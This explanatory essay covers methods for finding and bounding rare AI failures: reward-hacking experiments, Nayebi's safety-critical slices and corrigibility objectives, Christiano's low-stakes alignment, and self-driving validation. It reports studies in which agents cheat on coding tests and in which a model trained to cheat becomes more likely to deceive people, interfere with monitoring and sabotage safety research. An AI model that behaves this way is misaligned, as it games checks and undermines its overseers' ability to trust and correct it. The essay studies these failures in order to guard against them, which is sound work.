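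The grader's mistaken approval partly caused the cheating. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. It may have stayed high because the record still showed the agents a method that passed the test. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led to widespread cheating on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents on the second problem cheated. The models' weights never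 changed in these experiments, so the results show that cheating spread through what agents read but provide little evidence about lasting changes from training.

After Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat on the arithmetic game, they also cheated on ordinary programming benchmarks, where they had received no such training. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built from the same pretrained model. R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for V3, which had learned mainly from examples. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages cheating on new tasks, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

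Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found, according to Rogero, that a model that learned to cheat in training became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Wang and colleagues add that it sometimes cooperated with malicious goals. A few wrongly rewarded states can therefore affect behaviour in many states that training never sampled, even if the graders would have been accurate there.

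Anthropic then trained the model on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This looks like a real coverage failure, though in the remedy rather than the original cause. *Inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. With that permission, a model that cheats is still following instructions. Rogero cautions that the method has known gaps and that researchers don't fully understand why it works.

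## The proposal to concentrate oversight on safety-critical slices

An audit that catches common cheats will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. For failures this rare, Nayebi suggests that overseers concentrate on *safety-critical slices*, the parts of the task space where a failure would be severe, instead of trying to cover the whole space evenly. One slice might contain every conversation about combining medicines, and another might contain every moment when an agent is about to delete files.

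Within these slices, testers would use *adversarial sampling*, searching for inputs that make the system fail instead of waiting for them to turn up. The tests would run over many turns, because some dangerous states arise only late in a conversation. Developers would also give the system fewer objectives, since agreement gets harder in Nayebi's model as the number of objectives grows. Each slice would have its own tolerance ε and failure probability δ. Nayebi leaves open how to choose the slices and how strict to make each ε and δ.

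Separate budgets would help the patient with failing kidneys. This patient accounts for one conversation in a million, which is too rare to affect agreement at 1% tolerances over the whole task space. Suppose questions about combining medicines make up one conversation in 20,000. The patient then accounts for 2% of that slice. With a separate δ of 1% for the slice, the rater and the assistant no longer count as agreeing if they disagree about the patient.

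### Expected harm, slice by slice

Suppose overseers divide the task space into slices that don't overlap, and treat everything they haven't marked as one more slice. The expected harm per interaction is

Σ q_k × r_k × L_k,

where q_k is the share of interactions that fall in slice k, r_k is the *conditional failure rate* (the probability of failure given that the system is in that slice), and L_k is the average loss from a failure there.

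For example, suppose one interaction in 100,000 is critical, the system fails in one in 1,000 of these, and each failure costs a million dollars. Averaged over all interactions, the critical slice contributes one cent of expected harm per interaction. If the system also fails in 1% of all other interactions, costing one dollar each time, they add about another cent. Halving either failure rate would prevent about the same amount of harm, so overseers should start with whichever is easier to halve. Targeting can make testing the critical slice far less work.

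### How much targeting saves

Suppose overseers want 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 critical interactions. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 critical interactions without a failure. If they sample uniformly, only one draw in 100,000 is critical, so they need about 300 million draws. If they can sample directly from the slice, they need only 3,000. At one minute per judgement, this reduces the work from about 570 years to 50 hours.

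After release, a popular assistant soon produces 300 million conversations, and software could pick out the safety-critical ones for people to judge. Before release, however, developers have to write or simulate critical conversations, which may be easier or harder than real ones. In adversarial sampling, testers deliberately widen this difference by looking for failures. If they find 50, they don't know how often users would meet one unless they reweight the results, as some testers of self-driving cars do.

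The figure of 3,000 also assumes that the system never fails in the sample. A system that fails in one critical interaction in 10,000 has a tenth of the failure rate the overseers allow, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 draws. If the overseers accept one failure, they need about 4,700 draws to reach the same confidence.

Testing more slices also raises the number of draws needed per slice. If overseers test 20 slices whose failure rates are all just above the limit, they should expect to clear one by chance. To keep the chance of any wrong clearance below 5%, they can limit it to 0.25% for each slice, which takes about 6,000 clean draws per slice. The total is 120,000 draws, still a tiny fraction of 300 million.

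### When the boundary is wrong

These calculations assume that every critical interaction lies inside a marked slice. Suppose the overseers have left 1% of critical interactions unmarked, and the system fails in every unmarked one. Of the 10,000 critical interactions in a billion, the 9,900 marked ones produce about 10 failures at the permitted rate and the 100 unmarked ones produce 100, so over 90% of the serious failures happen outside the marked slice. Making the system ten times as reliable inside the slice would reduce the total from about 110 to 101, while marking half of the unmarked interactions would reduce it to about 60.

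The assumption that the system always fails outside the boundary is pessimistic. The table shows how many critical failures a billion interactions would produce there under other assumptions.

| Critical interactions left unmarked | System always fails | Fails 1 time in 10 | Fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The last column is realistic if the unmarked interactions resemble the marked ones, because the system can then apply what it learned inside the slice to them. If the unmarked interactions involve a kind of danger nobody thought of, the first column may be more realistic.

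Overseers would find it hard to tell whether they had missed 1% of critical interactions. The unmarked ones would make up one in 10 million of all interactions, so a uniform sample would need about 30 million draws to have a 95% chance of including even one. Someone would also have to recognise it as critical without relying on the boundary. Checking the boundary therefore requires much of the work that targeting saves. Incident reports can reveal gaps with less effort, but they usually arrive after the harm.

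Overseers can also draw the boundary more widely. Suppose a classifier marks 99% of critical interactions, but also marks one in 1,000 ordinary ones. Out of a billion interactions, it marks 9,900 critical ones and about a million ordinary ones, so only about 1% of the marked slice is critical. The overseers need about 300,000 draws from the slice to get 3,000 critical interactions, which is 100 times as many as with a perfect boundary but a thousandth as many as with uniform sampling.

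### Conditions for an acceptable gap

The *remaining gap* is the expected harm left after targeted oversight, both inside and outside the slices. Whether it is small enough depends first on overseers' ability to name the dangerous slices in advance and recognise them in use. Some AI companies already do this for a short list of dangerous subjects, with classifiers that screen conversations.

Evidence from real incidents suggests that such lists can be too narrow. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that recreates reported AI-agent incidents offline and pairs each with a control version that lacks only the suspected cause. It reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. Most incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Overseers who marked only signs of an attack, such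 as *prompt injection* (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), would have left these incidents outside the boundary.

Agents built on five current models still made the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. This supports targeting, but the researchers could write those warnings because the incidents had already happened.

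Since overseers can't list everything that might go wrong outside the slices, they also need to keep losses there bounded and reversible. For instance, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recommends keeping the credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach. An agent that can edit only a copy of a database may ruin the copy in ways nobody predicted, but the owner can make another.

Optimisation can make the calculation wrong by changing the frequencies q_k. If training penalises failures only in the marked slices, it can still favour highly scored errors outside them. Choosing the best of 100 complete runs could then increase the number of unmarked failures from 100 to as many as 10,000. Overseers therefore need to measure the frequencies again after training or selection, and to limit how strongly either can favour outcomes that nobody has checked.

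A low average failure rate can also hide a needle state in a marked slice. If a state makes up one in 10,000 of the slice, 3,000 draws have a 74% chance of missing it. The state would come up about once in a billion interactions. If a failure there does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure in the slice, that one failure does 100 times as much harm as the ten failures the overseers permitted. The overseers could give the state its own slice only if they knew about it.

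### Errors that retraining can correct

How much the overseers can safely leave unmarked depends on how quickly they can correct mistakes. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, and only the system's average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then train on decisions as they arise, without having to anticipate the difficult ones. A new kind of input may cause errors for a while, but the total harm stays small. In a high-stakes situation, a few errors can do irreversible damage before retraining takes effect.

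Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to do worse than an aligned system by at most on the order of

ρk√T.

Suppose ρ is one dollar and k is 1,000. Over a billion decisions, the total shortfall is on the order of 32 million dollars, or three cents per decision. Over 100 billion decisions, the average falls to about a third of a cent per decision. If a single decision could cost a billion dollars, these shortfalls would be a billion times larger, and the bound would be useless. Such a bound has been proved for a standard training method when the training loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly.

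The same reasoning suggests how to choose slices. Suppose an error occurs once a day and developers take 30 days to notice it and retrain the system, so it happens 30 times. That may be tolerable if each error spoils a sauce, but not if each one puts someone in hospital, so the medical error belongs in a marked slice. If developers could correct errors within an hour, they could leave more of the task space unmarked.

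Retraining helps only if the training signal is right about the new data, so it won't remove a cheat that the grader accepts. Christiano's argument assumes a good objective, and finding one is the problem that the low-stakes setting isolates. The cheating on coding tests suggests that existing techniques haven't largely solved this problem, because a lot of the cheating was frequent and reversible, and it still occurred in models tested in 2026. One later commenter on Christiano's essay thought existing techniques had largely solved it.

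Small losses can also add up. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still cause great harm there if people didn't understand where the steps were leading. Overseers therefore have to watch the total effect of unmarked interactions as well as limit the loss from each one.

Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes. He says researchers know how to define the first part but not quite how to formulate the second. Nayebi's slices mostly concern the second part, so it is not surprising that they are hard to name in advance.

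### Five ranked objectives

Overseers also have to decide what behaviour to enforce in the slices. Nayebi recommends training a small set of values into the system there, with priority over its RLHF reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) sets out these values and proves some guarantees about them. A *corrigible* agent shuts down when people ask it to, doesn't interfere with its off switch, makes sure that any agents it creates behave the same way, and otherwise does its task.

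Suppose a hospital asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent considers deleting old backups. Nayebi gives it five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference: it proposes the deletion and waits for a person to approve it.
2. Switch access: it doesn't change the chance that its off switch will work, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness: it doesn't call the backups duplicates if they aren't.
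4. Caution: it leaves people's other options largely as they were. The agent measures this by how much its action affects a list of other goals, so deleting the only copy of something scores badly.
5. Task reward: it frees as much space as it can. This can be an ordinary RLHF score.

The ranking is meant to stop the agent from trading safety for task reward. Nayebi proves that an agent maximising an ordinary single reward can't always be corrigible. For instance, if it can tamper with its reward to get more than twice the normal maximum for ever, tampering is its best policy.

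Nayebi's agent also maximises a single number, but that number is a weighted sum whose weights are far enough apart to enforce the ranking. For example, suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest nonzero caution penalty is 0.1. Weights of 80, 60, 41, 40 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The smallest caution penalty lowers the agent's score by 4 points, while doing its task better can raise the score by at most 2 points.

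Deference would take a great deal of human time without slices. At ten seconds each, a person would need over 300 years to approve a billion actions. Approving only the 10,000 critical actions would take about 28 hours, or about 2,800 hours with the classifier that also marks a million ordinary ones.

Requiring approval protects people only if the overseer sometimes refuses it. Nayebi gives an example of a fully corrigible agent that does harm because its overseer approves everything. The proof that people benefit from the five objectives assumes that the overseer stops any action whose expected result, given what the overseer knows, is worse than shutting the agent down.

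### What the failure bounds require

A real agent would learn these objectives from data and pursue them imperfectly. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model).

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned objective, ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above, C is about 0.55. To guarantee a failure rate below one in 1,000, even a perfect planner would need a learned objective that was never wrong by more than about 0.0005 points, on a scale spanning more than 300 points.

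The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories. A finite sample can't establish such a limit without further assumptions, because a reward model with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong about a rare reply.

The theorem assumes more than its proof needs. The proof uses only the average error over the histories that the agent reaches and those that a corrected version of it would reach. A badly scored history therefore matters little unless one of these two agents would reach it often. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain a challenge. In the February 2026 version, he adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

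The guarantee is much weaker for long tasks because the bound on failure grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Nayebi discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round. For γ = 0.9, the bound includes a factor of about 17 for ten rounds and about 340,000 for 100 rounds.

The weights also have to be large enough to outweigh any effect on later rewards. Nayebi's appendix puts the highest γ for which suitable weights exist at 1/3, and suggests clipping the rewards when γ is higher. Even 1/3 seems too high. The margin that protects caution must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the first four weights, but the margin is at most the fourth weight. The first four weights add up to more than four times the fourth, so γ has to be below 1/9. An agent with γ = 1/9 would value a reward two rounds away at only about 1% of its full value.

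Another part of the theorem bounds the gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent commits none of the listed failures. For 100 rounds, it shows only that the chance of the loss exceeding 0.9 is at most 99.6%. All of these figures are upper bounds, so an actual agent might do far better, but overseers couldn't use them to certify an agent that works for hours.

### An objection to ranking

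One reader of Nayebi's work objected that an agent with strictly ranked objectives would in practice pursue only the first. If two plans differed by one in a trillion in their probability of satisfying that objective, the agent would choose the more likely one, even if the other were far better in every other way. The lower objectives would only break exact ties, which are rare when an agent is uncertain about the future.

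Nayebi again replied that the safety objectives test only the agent's next step. For example, waiting for approval always earns the full score for deference, so ties are normal. Only the task reward takes long-term outcomes into account, and it has the lowest priority.

This is a good answer for deference but a weaker one for truthfulness. An agent that is 99.9% sure of a statement scores slightly higher on truthfulness by saying nothing, because silence contains no false sentences. Under a strict ranking, it would stay silent unless it was certain. With the weights above, a 0.1% risk of a false statement lowers its expected score by only 0.08 points, so it would speak if that helped enough with its task. But it would then be trading a little truthfulness for task reward, which the ranking was supposed to prevent.

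Caution raises a similar problem, because almost every action affects something. If the smallest possible penalty were one in a million, caution would need more than two million times the weight of the task reward. Nayebi's February 2026 version suggests ignoring impacts below some threshold. This would let the agent work normally, but it could also do a lot of damage through steps that each fall below the threshold.

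Another reader wanted the core values to include a rule against killing everyone. Nayebi answered that this could be one of the goals on the caution list. That would work, and a varied list might also protect things that nobody put on it, if harming them affected the listed goals. Developers would still have to anticipate any danger that didn't affect those goals, as they do when they choose slices.

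### Checking an arbitrary agent

Overseers may also need to check an agent that an attacker has modified. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof takes any computer program and builds an agent that runs it and misbehaves only if the program finishes. A perfect checker could then determine whether any program finishes, but this is the *halting problem*, which no program can solve in general.

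The result rules out a universal safety filter, but developers could still prove that a particular agent is safe. Overseers can also run the agent many times for a fixed number of steps and count its violations. Nayebi proves that such checks are efficient and can keep the agent's weights and its users' data private.

However, an agent passes the safety test in Nayebi's proof whenever its estimated failure rate is below one in four. An agent that broke the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, overseers would still need about 3,000 clean runs in each slice. The agent could also misbehave just after the last step they checked. Nayebi recommends repeating short audits throughout the agent's use. These audits could detect a gradual change but might come too late to prevent a single irreversible act.

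## Testing self-driving cars for very rare failures

A fatal car crash is irreversible too, and engineers who test self-driving cars have worked on this problem longer than anyone else who tests learned systems. Their standard is demanding because people in the United States drive nearly 100 million miles for every road death.

### How far a test car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars must drive to show they are reliable. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their report, gives the simplest case. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, testers need 275 million miles without a death, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover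 that distance.

A safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. Once deaths occur, testers need far more miles. For a car 20% safer than human drivers, they would need about 5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance. Over that distance, human drivers would have around 55 deaths and the car around 44. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't show that a car is safe enough to release.

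Engineers had already faced a harder version of the problem in life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required reliability was often too high for anyone to demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that they wrote the earlier paper in response to a demand that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

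Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined two possible shortcuts. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they still require too much testing. The other shortcut is to run several separately written programs together. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, if their failures were independent. But to confirm independence, testers would have to look for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the combined system.

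These calculations assume that nothing changes. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion if the car and its use stay the same and accident-free driving is the only evidence. But developers keep updating their software, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count of accident-free miles.

In practice, developers release a few cars and use their record to justify releasing more. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable and propose a way to limit the risk. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, provides an example of a small release. Its cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Even with no deaths,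 that distance could rule out only death rates above about 3,700 times the human rate. But the short distance also limited the harm, since even 100 times the human rate would have meant 0.08 deaths on average.

### Staging dangerous situations more often

Testers can avoid most of this driving by making dangerous situations more common in tests than on the road, then correcting for the difference. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Suppose situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the tests. After n tests, the estimated crash rate is

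(1/n) × Σ c(x_i) × P(x_i)/q(x_i),

where x_i is the situation in test i, and c(x_i) is 1 if the test ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. If testers stage a situation a thousand times too often, each crash in it gets a thousandth of the weight, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, the self-driving car crashes in 1% of those cases, and it never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is one in 10 million trips. Testers run 10,000 simulated trips and stage a cut-in on half of them, so they should see about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000, and the estimate is

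50 × (1/50,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

With 50 crashes, the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 per 10 million trips. Seeing 50 crashes in ordinary traffic would take 500 million trips.

Now suppose there is a second danger that nobody thought to include in the tests. On one trip in a million, a police officer waves traffic through a red light, and the car crashes on half of those trips.

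| Situation | Frequency on the road | Frequency in tests | Chance of a crash | True crashes per 10 million trips | Estimated crashes per 10 million trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Officer directs traffic | 1 in a million | Never | 50% | 5 | 0 |

The true crash rate is now six times the estimate, but the test results are the same as before. More tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. The formula gives the right average only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that can occur and cause a crash.

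A tiny q(x) is nearly as bad. If the officer appeared in one test in a million, the same rate as on the road, 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of never including the scene. If the scene did appear and the car crashed, the crash would have a weight of 1 and add one in 10,000 to the estimate, which is 1,000 times the rate from cut-ins. Almost every estimate would therefore be far off, even though the estimates would be correct on average.

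### Choosing the critical moments

A real drive is a long series of small moves, so its weight is a product of many ratios, one for each move. If testers doubled the probability of each of 50 moves, the weight would be 1/2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. Estimates become very unstable when weights vary this much, so testers need to intervene rarely and at the right moment.

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), trained a neural network to do this. The surrounding cars in their simulator normally behave like cars in recorded traffic, choosing among 33 manoeuvres every tenth of a second. A *criticality measure*, which roughly estimates the chance of a crash within the next second or so, identifies dangerous moments. It also selects one nearby car and a hostile manoeuvre for it, such as cutting in. The network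 sets the probability that the car makes this manoeuvre.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gave the network almost nothing to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uncritical moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network's only goal was to make the tested car crash, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

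For the full method, Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for making the estimate less variable. One version collected its training data with the same policy it was training. That policy caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy solved the problem.

The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

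| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with the trained network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car with open-source driving software called Autoware reacted to virtual traffic.

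To check the method, Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic. The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the crash rates in the two kinds of traffic agreed for each type of crash, within the precision of the tests, and so did the distributions of crash severity and near misses. This is good evidence that the method reproduces the simulator's crash rate. It doesn't show whether the simulator matches real roads, and finding out would take 25 million ordinary laps of a track, which is too many to drive.

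Feng and colleagues' simulator also covers only moving objects and the shape of the road. It leaves out the four other layers of a driving situation that they list: road furniture and rules, temporary changes, weather and similar conditions, and digital information.

Some of the same researchers have since tested a newer version of Autoware. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it had 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown unsafe scenarios, so targeted tests can reveal new dangers as well as measure known ones.

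### Restricting where the car drives

Another way to shrink the task space is to keep the car out of parts of it. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning they do all the driving themselves, but only in certain places and conditions, called the *operational design domain*. From 2021 to 2024, for example, Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways. In the slice formula, fixing a fault lowers a slice's failure rate r_k, while restricting the domain lowers its frequency q_k, ideally to zero. If q_k is zero for icy roads because the car never drives on them, developers don't need to know how it would fail there.

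This works only if the car or its operator recognises the edge of the domain in time. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded road in April 2026 and failed to stop. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 cars. (In these cases, a recall means a software update.)

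An operator can also expand the domain too soon. Waymo extended its service to freeways, and by June 2026 its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo took its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. They were back by November, when California banned them from its freeways over further work-zone incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide.

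### The record of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
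| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't count fatal crashes separately. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths statistically. Its record also combines many versions of the software, and none of the areas it covers gets much snow.

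Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 with the rate for human drivers. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

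They found no fatal crashes, but only about 1.1 would be expected at the human rate, so even an average human driver would have had a 33% chance of having none. Rare types of crash are also hard to assess. The ratio for crashes involving cyclists was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, which is too wide to be informative. Waymo's longer record has 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected.

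The figures for human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept were empty. The results may not apply to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that those companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Failures that the averages hide

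Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can play down unusual cases, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. For example, NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, so these cases wouldn't appear in the injury figures.

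Waymo identified a software fault and said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025. But most of the violations came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and in November 2026 regulators began investigating whether it had worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Stopped school buses are a familiar danger that any list of safety-critical slices for driving should include, but neither naming this slice nor the first repair ensured that the car behaved well in it.

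A second failure is harder to anticipate. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer, and the car had a collision. Waymo updated its software in November 2026. Testers could stage police directions thousands of times without hiding the officer halfway through, and their estimate would leave out this failure.

Floods, work zones, school-bus signals and police directions are mostly in the layers that Feng and colleagues' simulator omits. Waymo has its own tests, but these failures suggest that even a very good model of how other cars move covers only part of the danger.

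### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI can also stage rare dangers in tests, restrict a system's domain and release it gradually. For instance, a hospital could limit an assistant to questions about medicines on an approved list. But this restriction would remove much of what makes a general-purpose assistant useful, and it is harder to tell when a conversation has left its domain than when a car has left Phoenix.

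Importance sampling is harder to apply to an AI assistant because it requires P(x), the real frequency of each situation. Recorded traffic gives a reasonable estimate of what a nearby car will do in the next tenth of a second. Nobody has comparable figures for every combination of prompt, conversation and tool output, and those frequencies could change when a new group of people started using the assistant. There is also no obvious criticality measure. The speed and position of two cars show that a crash is close, but a question about two medicines looks harmless unless one notices the patient's kidney results.

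Traffic situations, such as an officer waving cars through a red light, also occur about as often whether or not the car handles them well. But people who want to misuse an AI system look for whatever its testers missed, and training can favour a mistake that the reward model scores highly. In the example above, suppose this kind of search made the officer's scene occur on one trip in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The crash rate would rise from 6 in 10 million to about 5 in 10,000, although the car hadn't changed. An estimate based on the old frequencies would still be one in 10 million.

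Finally, miles and crashes are fairly easy to count. AI developers can count conversations, but they often can't tell which ones led to harm. A driverless taxi company usually learns within minutes that its car has hit someone, but a patient who takes the wrong medicines on an AI's advice may never tell the developer, or even connect the illness with the advice.

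## Forecasting language-model failures that no test has shown

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. Testers who have access to those probabilities can therefore work out how likely a harmful answer was, even if the model never gave it.

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues used this to forecast failures from small tests. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a particular harmful sentence, testers can calculate this chance without sampling any answers, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. For example, a sentence of eight tokens that each have a 10% chance has a probability of one in 100 million.

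### From a thousand queries to a million

Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, so the risk comes mainly from the worst few. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then borrow from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of record highs. They assume that, among the highest scores, the share of queries scoring above ψ follows

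ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a.

The quantity −ln p_n is proportional to n^(1/a), so each tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a constant factor.

Suppose developers ask a medical assistant 1,000 test questions and, for each, calculate the probability that it answers with a particular sentence approving a dangerous combination of medicines. The highest probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in 100 million. Ten of 1,000 is 1 in 100, so the tenth highest approximates the highest probability among 100 queries. A line through these two points has a ≈ −3.32 and b ≈ −14.3. The number of zeros in the odds falls from eight at 100 queries to four at 1,000, and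 on this line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 3 | Forecast |

If the assistant had answered each test question once, the chance of seeing even one failure would have been about one in 9,000. Yet extending the same line gives a forecast of about six failures in a million questions. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 1,000 questions would be consistent with up to 3,000 failures in a million. The forecast from the line is much more precise, but only if the line continues beyond the test.

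The forecast is also sensitive to luck. If the worst test question had a probability of one in 100,000, the forecast for a million questions would be 6% instead of 32%. If it had a probability of one in 1,000, the forecast would be 70%. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some remains.

The formula also implies that the highest probability approaches 100% as n grows, so it can't describe a behaviour that no query elicits more than 1% of the time. Extreme value theory allows two other shapes of tail, and Jones and colleagues chose this one partly by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls during training. The main evidence for their choice is therefore how well the forecasts worked.

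### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they had another model write 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. They made forecasts from as few as 100 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler *log-normal* method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

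| Quantity forecast | Largest number of queries | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful sentence | 90,000 | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
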